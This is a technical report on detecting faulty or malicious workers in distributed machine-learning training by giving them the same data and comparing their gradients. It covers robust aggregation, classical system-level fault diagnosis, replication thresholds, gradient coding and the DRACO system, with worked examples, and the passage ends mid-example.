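# Redundant data assignment in distributed training: detecting faulty and malicious workers by comparing their results

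## Why several workers are given the same data

Redundant data assignment is a way to catch wrong results in distributed training, in which many machines train one machine-learning model together. A central machine gives the same piece of training data to several of the others and compares their results. Machines that run the same calculation on the same data should return the same numbers, so a mismatch means that at least one of them is wrong. Engineers have used such comparisons to diagnose faulty computers since the 1960s, and researchers have used them in training neural networks since 2018.

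### One step of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w. For each example i in the training data, a loss function Lᵢ(w) measures how badly the model does on that example, and training looks for a w that makes the average loss small. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(w) is a vector with one entry for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so a small step the opposite way reduces the loss. A pass over the whole dataset for every step would be slow, and most training therefore uses a random batch B of b examples at a time:

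new w = w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇Lᵢ(w), with the sum running over the examples i in B.

The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Data-parallel training divides that sum among machines. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, which common software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow supports. One machine, the server, stores the data and the model, and the other K machines are the workers. In each round the server draws a batch, splits it into f disjoint pieces called files (shards in some papers), and sends out the files and the current w. Each worker adds up the gradients of the examples it holds and returns the sum. The server adds the sums together, divides by b, updates w and starts the next round. The training is synchronous, meaning that the server waits for every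 worker before it updates w.

Without redundancy, f equals K and each worker gets one file. The result is the same as on a single machine, because a sum does not depend on how it is divided, and each machine does only 1/K of the work.

### What one wrong gradient can do

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters on files of equal size, so the server can average their results. Workers 1 to 4 return (1.0, 2.1), (1.2, 1.8), (0.7, 2.2) and (1.1, 1.9), which average to (1, 2). Worker 5 returns (−9, −18). The average of all five is (−1, −2), the exact opposite of the average of the first four, so the server takes a step that makes the loss worse.

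Worker 5 could have made the average equal any target U by sending 5U minus the sum of the other four vectors. For U = (1000, 0), that is (4996, −8). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, used the same algebra to prove that if the server combines the vectors by any fixed weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, a single worker can make the result equal any vector. Hitting a target exactly requires knowing what the others sent, but one huge random vector ruins the average without that knowledge. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a few wrong messages of moderate size, which are harder to spot, can still reduce accuracy considerably.

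Worker 5 in the example may have been wrong by accident or through malice. In either case, the literature calls it Byzantine, meaning that it may return anything. This report also calls such a worker faulty. A worker that follows its instructions is called honest, even when the only concern is broken hardware. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on how computers can reach agreement when some of them fail arbitrarily or act maliciously. Yin and colleagues list crashes, bad hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication among the ordinary causes, and add coordinated attacks. The model is attractive because a defence that works against arbitrary behaviour works against all of these, but it is also demanding because the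 defence must withstand failures that no broken chip would produce.

### Comparing gradients of different data

One family of defences, called robust aggregation, still gives every worker a different file but replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of wrong vectors cannot move far. Yin and colleagues analyse two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each entry and averages the rest. On the five vectors above, the median gives (1.0, 1.9) and the trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, gives about (0.93, 1.93), both close to (1, 2).

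Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which selects one of the workers' vectors and leaves it unchanged. Each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to the K − q − 2 vectors closest to it, where q is the largest number of faulty workers the designer assumes. Krum selects the vector with the lowest score. If the score included the distances to all the other vectors, two faulty workers could defeat the rule together. One would send a vector so remote that it shifted the centre of the whole collection, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre. In the example, K = 5 and q = 1, so each score uses the two nearest vectors, and Krum selects worker 4's vector, which has a score of 0.07. Krum's guarantee requires that 2q + 2 < K and that the honest gradients do not scatter too widely around the true one.

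That last condition is where the approach runs into trouble. Suppose worker 5 is in perfect order and its file happens to contain rare images on which the model does very badly, so that (−9, −18) is the correct gradient for that file. The server receives the same five vectors as before, but now (−1, −2) is the right answer, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all miss it. No rule that looks only at the vectors can be right in both cases. (Blanchard and colleagues even list a biased distribution of the data among the possible causes of a Byzantine failure, which puts the two cases under one name.)

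Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a formal version of this argument in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Let δ be the fraction of faulty workers and let ζ² bound the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the squared gradient at the final model, which should be zero at an optimum, is at least of the order of δζ², however long training continues. Shi and colleagues accordingly split the error of such methods into an optimisation error, which shrinks with more training, and a Byzantine error, which does not.

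Karimireddy and colleagues also ran a test with no faulty workers, training a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 workers, with some digits much rarer than others. When every worker drew on the same mixture of digits, the plain average reached 98.8% accuracy and the median 97.7%. When the workers held different digits, the average stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4% because both rules discarded the gradients for the rare digits. In a further test, 5 of 25 workers sent copies of one honest worker's gradient, so every message the server received was a genuine gradient. With differing data, accuracy dropped to 37% under Krum, compared with 93% under the plain average.

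Robust aggregation can avoid most of these losses. The paper's remedy, averaging the vectors in small random buckets before applying the rule, brought the median back from 80.4% to 95.6% in the test without attackers. A different rule, which clips each vector's distance from a running guess, lost almost nothing in either test. The paper also shows that training can reach the true optimum if the model is large enough to fit every worker's data at once, because honest gradients then become more alike as training goes on.

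A server that owns the data can also shuffle it, which removes systematic differences between files. Chance differences remain, and they are large enough to hide a malicious gradient. The ALIE attack ("a little is enough") estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and, in every round, sends a vector a small number of standard deviations from the mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any aggregation rule. If q of the K workers are faulty, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is, in the worst case, at least q/(K − 2q) times the variance of the honest vectors. With 3 faulty workers out of 15, that is a third of the variance. The paper's definition excludes the case in which all the honest vectors are equal, because they then form a majority and any reasonable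 rule should output their common value.

### Comparing gradients of the same data

Honest workers given the same data return the same gradient. Suppose worker 5 returns (−9, −18) and the server gives its file to two more workers. If they also return (−9, −18), the data are unusual and the gradient should count. If they both return (1.1, 2.0), worker 5 is wrong. The server doesn't need to estimate how much honest gradients normally vary, and it can detect even a small falsification, such as (1.1001, 2.0) in place of (1.1, 2.0). A malicious worker can't avoid detection by copying an honest worker's gradient either, unless that worker has the same file. With up to q faulty workers, q + 1 copies are enough to reveal a fault and 2q + 1 are enough to outvote it. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) gives these thresholds.

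*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) compares robust aggregation with redundancy. Robust aggregation leaves an error that grows with the differences in the data. Redundancy can bring the error to zero, as if there had been no faulty workers, but it requires much more computation.

### One assignment in three forms

An assignment specifies which of the K workers process which of the f files. The number of copies r is the number of workers that process each file, and the load l is the number of files each worker processes. If every worker has the same load, the number of worker-file pairs is K·l counted by worker and f·r counted by file, so l = fr/K.

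Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, illustrate their method on a cluster with K = 6, f = 4 and r = 3, and hence l = 2. One assignment of that size is easy to find by hand. Call the files A, B, C and D. There are exactly six ways to choose two files out of four, and there are six workers, so let each worker take a different pair. In a table with a 1 wherever a worker holds a file, this gives:

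| Worker | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to l = 2 and each column to r = 3. The table, treated as a matrix H, can also be used to find which workers have results in common to compare. In the product of H and its transpose, the entry for workers i and j is the number of files they share. Workers 1 and 2 share one file, but workers 1 and 6 share none, so the server can never check them against each other directly. The same is true of workers 2 and 5, and of workers 3 and 4.

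The same information can be drawn as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of points and lines only between points of different kinds. The six workers are points on the left, the four files are points on the right, and each 1 in the table is a line joining a worker to a file. The graph has twelve lines, two at each worker and three at each file. Researchers can then use graph theory to study how many different files a given set of workers are assigned between them.

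Or leave the lines out and describe each file by the set of workers that hold it:

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {1, 4, 5}, C = {2, 4, 6}, D = {3, 5, 6}.

A collection of points together with such sets is a hypergraph. Each of its "lines" joins three points here, instead of the two in an ordinary graph. Konstantinidis and colleagues identify files by these sets and borrow patterns from the mathematical theory of designs, where the sets are called blocks. Any two of the four sets above share exactly one worker, which is easier to see in this form than in the table. Two files can also have identical sets. If workers 1, 2 and 3 all process A and B while workers 4, 5 and 6 all process C and D, then K, f, r and l are unchanged, but A and B now have the same set. This pattern is called a group assignment.

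### What the comparison takes for granted

The server must be trustworthy, because it assigns the data, compares the results and updates the model. Blanchard and colleagues make the same assumption for robust aggregation, and note that running several copies of the server can protect against its failure. The server must also be free to send any file to any worker. This is easy to arrange in a data centre or on rented cloud machines, but it rules out ordinary federated learning, in which a phone or a hospital trains on records that never leave it, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Li and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which spreads data over machines to use their computing power, from federated learning, where the data are spread out from the start. Konstantinidis and colleagues state that their methods do not apply to federated learning.

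Every guarantee assumes that at most q workers are faulty. If workers 1, 2 and 3 in the example all fail and return the same wrong vector for file A, the three copies agree and comparing them does not expose the error. Konstantinidis and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the workers are faulty, q < K/2, but detection by comparing copies depends on how many faulty workers are assigned the same file.

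Honest workers must also return exactly equal results for the same data. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ensured this in their system, where the server accepts the vector returned most often for each file. They add that a server could group nearly equal vectors together if rounding caused small differences between honest results.

Finally, some workers send nothing. The server cannot wait forever in a synchronous round, and papers differ on what it should do at the deadline. Blanchard and colleagues substitute a vector of zeros, while *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) treats a missing message as proof of a fault.

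### From random faults to informed attackers

Modeling faulty workers means choosing both which workers are wrong and what they send. The choice of workers matters a great deal when data is assigned redundantly, but it hardly matters under plain robust aggregation, because there each worker holds one file and all workers are alike.

Suppose two of the six workers are faulty (q = 2) and the server accepts, for each file, the vector that at least two of its three copies share. A file is distorted if the server accepts a wrong gradient for it. Two faulty workers can distort a file only if both hold it and send the same wrong vector. Of the 15 possible pairs of workers, 3 hold any given file. If the faulty pair is random, each file is therefore distorted with probability at most 3/15, and the expected number of distorted files is at most 4 × 3/15 = 0.8, under both the table's pattern and the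 group assignment. An attacker who knows the assignment can choose which pair to take over. Under the group assignment, he can choose workers 1 and 2 and distort both A and B, which is half the batch. In the table's pattern, no two workers share more than one file, so he can distort at most a quarter of the batch.

Konstantinidis and colleagues grade adversaries along these lines. In their weakest model, the faulty workers act independently, and each returns wrong gradients for every file it holds. Broken hardware comes close to this, because two chips that fail independently are very unlikely to produce the same wrong vector. In an intermediate model, the faulty workers are picked at random and stay the same for a number of rounds, and they coordinate by cheating only on files where they hold the majority. In the strongest model, the attacker knows the assignment and the server's detection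 method, directs all q workers together, and may choose a new set of them every round. They note that several earlier studies of redundancy considered only the weakest model. A guarantee proved for random faults may fail badly when an attacker chooses the faulty workers, as the group assignment did above.

Attacks also differ in what the malicious workers send. Experiments commonly use a reversed gradient (the true one multiplied by a negative number), a constant vector, or the ALIE attack, which Konstantinidis and colleagues regard as the most sophisticated in the literature on deep learning. These differences matter most to robust aggregation, because it relies only on distance from the honest vectors. If at least one honest worker processes the same file, any of these attacks produces a disagreement between the results.

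### The price

Having r workers compute every gradient takes r times the computation. In the six-worker example, each worker processes two of the four files, or half the batch, instead of the sixth it would process without copies. Traffic also grows, from six vectors per round to twelve, because the server needs a separate result for each file to compare the copies.

In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues considered the classical remedy for unreliable machines, in which every machine performs every step, and rejected it because the extra computation and communication would cancel the benefit of distributing the work. Assignments with r well below K repeat less work, but they still reduce throughput in every round, whether or not a worker fails. For example, a cluster that computes everything three times processes as much training data as a cluster a third of its size.

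## What comparing copies can and cannot establish, from 1967

When two copies of a gradient differ, the server cannot tell from the mismatch alone which worker is wrong. Whether it can find out depends on how many workers may be faulty and which workers have files in common. Engineers have studied the same problem in multiprocessor computers since the 1960s, under the name "system-level diagnosis". Most of their findings also apply to distributed training.

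### Processors that test each other

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, expected the next generation of computers to consist of single-chip units that could test one another. Their model appeared in a journal in 1967, and engineers now call it the PMC model after their initials. A system has n units. When unit u tests unit v, the outcome is 0 if u finds v in order and 1 if u finds v faulty. A fault-free tester is always right, but a faulty one may report either value, whatever the state of v. Someone outside the system has to work out which units are faulty from the full set of outcomes, called the syndrome. The model has no attacker, but Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, point out that arbitrary reports from faulty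 units correspond to what researchers now call Byzantine faults.

The report's first example is a ring of five units, each of which tests the next. Suppose only unit 1 is faulty. Units 2, 3 and 4 report 0, unit 5 reports 1, and unit 1 may report either value, x. Starting with unit 2's, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 1, x. Anyone who knows there is a single fault can find it, because the faulty unit is the one that gets a 1 after three 0s in a row.

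If unit 2 is also faulty and both faulty units report 0, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, which unit 1 could have produced alone. These outcomes show that unit 1 is faulty but not whether unit 2 is. Preparata and colleagues therefore defined two kinds of diagnosability, both of which assume that no more than t units are faulty. A system is one-step t-fault diagnosable, or t-diagnosable, if the syndrome is always enough to identify every faulty unit. It is sequentially t-fault diagnosable if the syndrome is always enough to identify at least one of them, which an engineer can then replace before testing again. The ring of five is 1-diagnosable and sequentially diagnosable for up to two faults.

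Some limit t on the number of faulty units is necessary. The hypothesis that all units are faulty fits every possible syndrome, as Zhu notes in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017).

Preparata and colleagues proved that a system of n units can be t-diagnosable only if n ≥ 2t + 1, however the tests are arranged. Suppose n = 2t, and all the units in one half are faulty while those in the other half are fault-free. The fault-free units report 0 about each other and 1 about every faulty unit. The faulty units can likewise report 0 about each other and 1 about every fault-free unit. The syndrome would be identical if the two halves swapped roles, so it can't be used to determine which half to replace.

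With 2t + 1 units, of which at most t are faulty, diagnosis is possible if every unit tests every other. If every test in a closed loop gives 0 and one unit in the loop is fault-free, its 0 is true, so the next unit is fault-free too, and so on around the loop. The units in such a loop are therefore either all faulty or all fault-free. At least t + 1 units are fault-free, so some loop of 0s has at least t + 1 members. They can't all be faulty, so they are all fault-free, and their tests of the remaining units are reliable.

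A fault-free majority (n ≥ 2t + 1) is not enough, because at least t other units must also test each unit. If only t − 1 units test it and all of them are faulty, their results cannot reliably show whether it is the t-th faulty unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other.

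In large machines, the number of testers usually limits diagnosis more tightly than the majority condition does. A hypercube of dimension 10 has 1,024 processors, each linked to 10 others. The majority condition alone would allow 511 faults. According to Chang, Chang and Chen (2004), in *Diagnosabilities of Regular Networks*, the network is only 10-diagnosable, because ten faulty neighbours can hide the state of the processor between them. They also consider pessimistic diagnosis, which has the less demanding aim of confining the faults to a small set of suspects that may include a fault-free processor. This raises the limit to 18. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) is part of continuing research on such limits under the assumption that every fault-free processor keeps at least g fault-free neighbours, which excludes the worst placements of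 faults.

Identifying every fault at once among n units, up to t of them faulty, takes at least n·t tests, since each unit needs at least t testers. Identifying faults one at a time takes far fewer, and Preparata and colleagues gave a design that uses n + 2t − 2. For 14 units with up to 6 faults, that is 24 tests instead of at least 84. Engineers can also save tests by choosing each one based on earlier outcomes. In *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis*, Duarte, Ziwich and Albini (2011) trace this approach to a 1981 proposal by Nakajima. Once the tests have shown that one unit is fault-free, that unit can test all the others. A complete diagnosis this way takes at most (n − 1) + t(t + 1) tests, which for 101 units and up to 10 faults is 210 instead of at least 1,010.

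All of these limits arise because two different sets of faulty units may produce the same syndrome. Chang and colleagues call such sets indistinguishable. A system is t-diagnosable if it has no two indistinguishable sets of at most t units each. Dahbura and Masson found an equivalent condition on the tests, which *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) restates. For any two different sets F₁ and F₂ of at most t units, some unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to only one of them. That tester is fault-free whichever set is faulty, so it reliably reports 1 if the faulty set contains the tested unit and 0 if it does not.

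### Processors whose results are compared

In the PMC model, a fault-free tester can recognise a wrong result by itself, whereas the server in distributed training can only compare several results of the same calculation. Malek introduced a comparison-based model in 1980, which Duarte and colleagues describe in their survey. Pairs of units carry out the same task, and a central observer that never fails compares their results. Malek assumed that the results of two fault-free units always match and that a faulty unit's result never matches that of any other unit, faulty or not.

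Under those assumptions, two units that match are both fault-free. If the observer can compare every pair, it can identify all the faulty units when there are at most n − 2 of them, because at least two fault-free units remain to match each other. With n − 1 faults, no units match, so the observer cannot tell which one is fault-free.

A year later, Chwa and Hakimi, in *Schemes for fault-tolerant computing* (1981), allowed faulty units to match each other. A match then doesn't prove that the two units are fault-free, and diagnosis is possible only if t < n/2, as in the PMC model. This assumption suits an attacker who controls several machines, or a software bug that causes the same error on all of them, while Malek's suits chips that fail independently. In 1996, Fuhrman and Nussbaumer proposed a compromise that limits the number of faulty units and sets a smaller limit on how many of them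 can return the same wrong result.

Detecting a fault takes fewer comparisons than identifying the faulty unit, even when faulty units can produce matching results. Suppose that at most 2 of 12 units are faulty. An observer can divide them into four groups of three and make two comparisons in each group, eight in all. Every group contains at least one fault-free unit, so if its three results match, all three are correct. Eight is the minimum, according to a 1992 analysis by Pelc that Duarte and colleagues summarise. Identifying all the faulty units from comparisons chosen in advance takes a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the number of units multiplied by the maximum number that can be faulty.

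In Maeng and Malek's 1981 model, the units compare each other's results and send the observer only the verdict, match or mismatch. A faulty comparator may report either. Faulty results never match in this model, as in Malek's original one, yet the condition for identifying up to t faulty units, for t ≥ 2, is again n ≥ 2t + 1. With nine units, a reliable observer comparing the results can identify up to seven faulty ones, but the limit is four if the units do the comparing. *On Self-Diagnosable Multiprocessor Systems* (1989) gives an algorithm that finds the faulty units in any diagnosable system of this kind in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of units.

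Volunteer computing projects compared results from machines that the organisers could not inspect. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, sent the same job to several home computers. BOINC, the software platform that grew out of it, lets each project set a quorum, the number of results that must arrive before the server compares them. If enough agree, the server accepts the common result. Otherwise, it sends the job to more volunteers. A quorum of two catches most accidental errors, but two colluding volunteers who receive the same job can get any result accepted.

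Distributed training with a trusted server is closest to Chwa and Hakimi's model, because the server's comparisons are reliable and malicious workers may send identical wrong gradients. One difference is that a worker shares different files with different workers, so the server has to combine evidence from many small comparisons.

### When two explanations fit the same answers

The argument about indistinguishable sets can be adapted to this setting. Suppose that at most q of the K workers are faulty. After a round, the server has r results for every file. It can check whether any given set F of at most q workers could alone have caused all the disagreements. F fits the results if, for every file, the workers outside F that hold it all returned the same gradient. That gradient may then be the true one, with every wrong copy coming from a member of F. If two holders of the same file outside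 F disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so F does not include every faulty worker.

Now suppose that two different sets, F₁ and F₂, both fit. If a file has a holder in neither set, that holder is honest under both explanations, so its gradient is correct whichever explanation is true. The choice between F₁ and F₂ can therefore affect a file's value only if all r of its holders belong to F₁ or F₂. Each set has at most q members, so this requires r ≤ 2q. With at least 2q + 1 copies, the server can determine the gradient even if it can't tell which workers are faulty.

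The honest holder plays the same role here as the tester outside both sets in Dahbura and Masson's condition, but the majority condition now applies to the holders of each file instead of the system as a whole. If 3 workers in a cluster of 1,000 are faulty and they are the only holders of some file, the 997 honest workers can't help, because none of them has computed that file's gradient.

Identifying faulty workers is also harder than identifying faulty processors. In the classical models, a faulty unit fails every test by a fault-free tester. A malicious worker can return correct gradients indefinitely, which does no harm but gives the server no evidence against it. If a set F fits the answers and has fewer than q members, it still fits after the server adds any other worker to it. The server can therefore prove that a worker is honest only if the disagreements already require q faulty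 workers among the others.

### How many copies of one file are enough

If the number of copies r is no greater than the number of faulty workers q, faulty workers may hold every copy of a file. If they all return the same wrong gradient, comparing the copies won't reveal the error. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies replicated tasks with a trusted central machine. It concludes that with so few copies, the central machine would have to compute every task itself in the worst case to know whether the results were correct.

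With r copies, where r is between q + 1 and 2q, at least r − q come from honest workers, so any wrong copy differs from a correct one and the server always detects the fault. The server can sometimes correct the fault too. Honest workers return at least r − q identical copies, so, as Rajesh and colleagues observe, any gradient returned by fewer than r − q workers must be wrong.

Take q = 4 and r = 6, so that at least two holders are honest. If the copies split five to one, the single copy is wrong and the server can accept the other five. If they split four to two, there are two possibilities. The four may be honest and the two faulty, or the four may be faulty and the two honest. Both are within the limit of four faulty workers, and in the latter case a majority vote gives the wrong gradient. (The "symmetrization attack" on schemes with trusted recomputation creates splits of this kind on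 purpose.)

When r is at least 2q + 1, the honest holders always win a majority vote. The paper on DRACO, a 2018 training system, proves that 2q + 1 is a lower bound on r.

These numbers assume that all q faulty workers can send the same wrong gradient. Suppose instead that at most c of them can, as in Fuhrman and Nussbaumer's model. Then c + 1 copies are enough to detect an error, because no wrong gradient can fill all of them. To correct it, the server needs q + c + 1 copies. At least c + 1 of those are correct, and no wrong gradient has more than c copies behind it. For q = 3, the requirements are:

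| Faulty workers that can send the same wrong gradient (c) | Copies to detect | Copies to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent faults) | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 (full coordination) | 4 | 7 |

An operator worried only about independent hardware faults can therefore detect them with two copies, however many workers are faulty. Protecting against coordinated attackers requires more copies for each additional worker they might control.

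### Seven workers and two sets of suspects

The thresholds above describe the worst case for a single file. A server that considers all the files together can sometimes do better, because each worker takes part in several comparisons. Consider seven workers and seven files with three copies each, where the files have these holders:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}.

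Every two workers share exactly one file, so the server can check any worker against any other. If only one worker is faulty, the two correct copies always outvote it. If workers 1 and 2 are both faulty, they can send the same wrong gradient for file {1, 2, 3}. Worker 3's gradient will then differ from theirs, but the mismatch is the same whether workers 1 and 2 are faulty or worker 3 is. A majority vote accepts the wrong gradient.

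What an attacker can do with three faulty workers depends on which three he takes over. With workers 1, 2 and 3, he controls every copy of one file and can falsify it without causing any disagreement. But no two of these workers share any other file, so he can win the vote only on that one. With workers 1, 2 and 4, he can win the vote on three files because he controls two of the three copies of each, but he doesn't control every copy of any file.

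Suppose that workers 1, 2 and 4 send identical wrong gradients wherever two of them meet and correct gradients everywhere else. The server receives the following results:

| Holders | Returned one gradient | Returned another |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| {1, 4, 7} | 1 and 4 | 7 |
| {2, 4, 6} | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| The other four files | all three holders | none |

A majority vote selects the wrong gradient for the first three files, so six wrong copies out of 21 distort three of the seven files, or 43% of the batch.

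Looking at all the files together does not help in this case. Six pairs of workers disagree: 1 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 6, 6 and 4, 4 and 7, and 7 and 1. Any set of suspects consistent with these disagreements must contain at least one worker from each pair. The pairs form a ring, so three suspects can cover all six pairs only if they are every other worker on it. That leaves two possibilities, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 6, 7}.

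Both sets fit the results. If workers 3, 6 and 7 were faulty, each would have sent a wrong gradient for one file, and the file's two honest holders would have outvoted it. A server that trusts majorities would draw this conclusion and might exclude 3, 6 and 7 from the cluster, which would leave one honest worker and three faulty ones. Pessimistic diagnosis doesn't help either, because the two sets together contain six of the seven workers.

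Only worker 5 is outside both sets. With at most three faulty workers, it must be honest, so the results for its files {3, 4, 5}, {2, 5, 7} and {1, 5, 6} are settled. The three files with disagreements remain in doubt. So does {3, 6, 7}, even though its copies all agree, because workers 3, 6 and 7 hold every copy and could be the faulty ones. In the agreement graph, the two explanations correspond to two groups of four workers, {3, 5, 6, 7} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, with no disagreements inside either group. This kind of tie also limits the detection methods of 2021 to 2023.

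This works only if the attacker limits his wrong gradients to files that two faulty workers share. Suppose that worker 1 also sends a wrong gradient for {1, 5, 6}, where it has no partner, and so disagrees with workers 5 and 6. The set {3, 6, 7} no longer fits, because workers 1 and 5 are both outside it and disagree with each other. Since only {1, 2, 4} still fits, the server can identify all three faulty workers and overturn the majority on all three distorted files, even though three copies are too few to guarantee anything against three faulty workers. A broken machine that returns wrong results on every file is therefore much easier to identify than an attacker who chooses which files to corrupt.

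Further rounds do not necessarily break the tie. If the server keeps the same assignment, workers 1, 2 and 4 can repeat the pattern in every round. If it reshuffles the assignment, workers 1 and 2 may share a file with worker 5. Returning a wrong gradient for that file would expose them, because {3, 6, 7} could not account for a disagreement between worker 5 and either of them. They can avoid exposure by returning the correct gradient and waiting for a better opportunity, so reshuffling reduces the damage without identifying anyone. To decide between the two sets, the server needs a correct gradient from a trusted source. If it computes the gradient for {1, 2, 3} itself, that one result shows whether workers 1 and 2 or worker 3 were wrong, and so identifies all three faulty workers.

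## Exact recovery by repeating every gradient (2018)

With 2q + 1 copies of every gradient, a majority vote always finds the correct one. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training system based on this rule. Its two methods of assigning gradients to workers came from research on the easier problem of workers that return results late.

### Gradient coding for slow workers

In synchronous training, one slow worker holds up all the others. For *Gradient Coding*, Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2016) rented 50 cheap machines on Amazon's EC2 cloud and found that a few took up to five times as long as usual to send a gradient. The same machines stayed slow for hours. A server that went ahead without them would keep leaving out the same data, so the model would learn little from it.

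The remedy was to give each file to several workers. If q workers may be slow, each file needs at least q + 1 holders, because with only q holders they could all be slow at once. Tandon and colleagues gave two assignments that achieve this minimum. In the group assignment, every member of a group of r workers gets the same files. In the cyclic assignment, the files form a circle and each worker takes r files in a row, starting one place further along than the previous worker. For six workers, six files and r = 3, the assignments are:

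| Worker | Group assignment | Cyclic assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, D, E |
| 4 | D, E, F | D, E, F |
| 5 | D, E, F | E, F, A |
| 6 | D, E, F | F, A, B |

Either way, the server can lose any two workers. In the group assignment, each worker sends the sum of its gradients and the server needs one sum from each group. This works only if K is a multiple of r, a restriction that *Generalized Fractional Repetition Codes for Binary Coded Computations* (2021) removed.

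The cyclic assignment works for any number of workers, but plain sums are not always enough. Suppose three workers hold two files each. If workers 1 and 2 send g₁ + g₂ and g₂ + g₃ and worker 3 is late, no combination of the two messages gives g₁ + g₂ + g₃. Tandon and colleagues therefore have each worker send a weighted combination:

- Worker 1 sends m₁ = ½g₁ + g₂.
- Worker 2 sends m₂ = g₂ − g₃.
- Worker 3 sends m₃ = ½g₁ + g₃.

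Any two of these messages are enough to recover the sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃, because it equals m₁ + m₃, 2m₁ − m₂ and m₂ + 2m₃. No worker needs to know in advance which workers will be late. For larger clusters, Tandon and colleagues draw the weights at random under a constraint that makes the method work with probability 1. *On Gradient Coding with Partial Recovery* (2021) lists later codes for the same problem, including some that shorten the messages.

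In one test, Tandon and colleagues trained a model with 241,915 parameters on 10 to 30 cloud machines. The model made much better predictions on new data with gradient coding than when the server ignored the slow machines. One reason was that the server had the full gradient and could use Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a faster training method that becomes unstable when gradients are noisy.

A false message is harder to handle than a missing one because the server can't identify which message to ignore. In the three-worker example, honest messages always satisfy m₁ = m₂ + m₃. If one worker sends a false message, the equation fails, but any of the three could be responsible. Two copies of each file are therefore enough to make up for one missing message but not to correct a false one.

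### A majority vote in each group

Chen and colleagues kept the two assignments and raised the number of copies from q + 1 to 2q + 1. For the group assignment, the server splits the workers into K/(2q + 1) groups and the batch into the same number of parts. Each worker computes the gradients for its group's part and sends their sum. For each group, the server accepts the vector that a majority of the workers returned. It then updates the model with the sum of the accepted vectors.

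Suppose q = 1 for the six workers in the table, and the gradients of files A to F are the numbers 1 to 6. Workers 1 to 3 should each return 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and workers 4 to 6 should each return 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If worker 2 returns −600, the first group's answers are 6, −600 and 6. The server accepts 6 from the first group and 15 from the second, and their sum, 21, is the correct total.

Each worker sends one vector no matter how many files it holds, so traffic is the same as without copies. The server can compare sums instead of individual gradients because all members of a group hold exactly the same files.

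The vote also takes little computation. Chen and colleagues use a method by Boyer and Moore that reads a group's answers once and keeps one candidate and a counter. An answer that matches the candidate raises the counter by one, and an answer that differs lowers it by one. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next answer becomes the candidate. If more than half of the answers are the same, that answer is the candidate at the end. The server's work grows in proportion to K, whereas the work for the aggregation rule Krum grows with K² because it compares every pair of vectors.

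### One weighted combination from each worker

In the cyclic assignment, no two workers hold the same set of files, so the server has no identical sums to compare and relies on the weights instead. An example based on one by Chen and colleagues has four workers, one of them faulty, and four files, each held by three workers. The gradients are g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2, g₃ = 3 and g₄ = 4, so the correct sum is 10.

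| Worker | Files | Message | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | m₁ = g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | m₂ = −g₂ − 2g₃ + g₄ | −4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1 | m₃ = g₁ − g₃ + 2g₄ | 6 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 2 | m₄ = 2g₁ + g₂ + 3g₄ | 16 |

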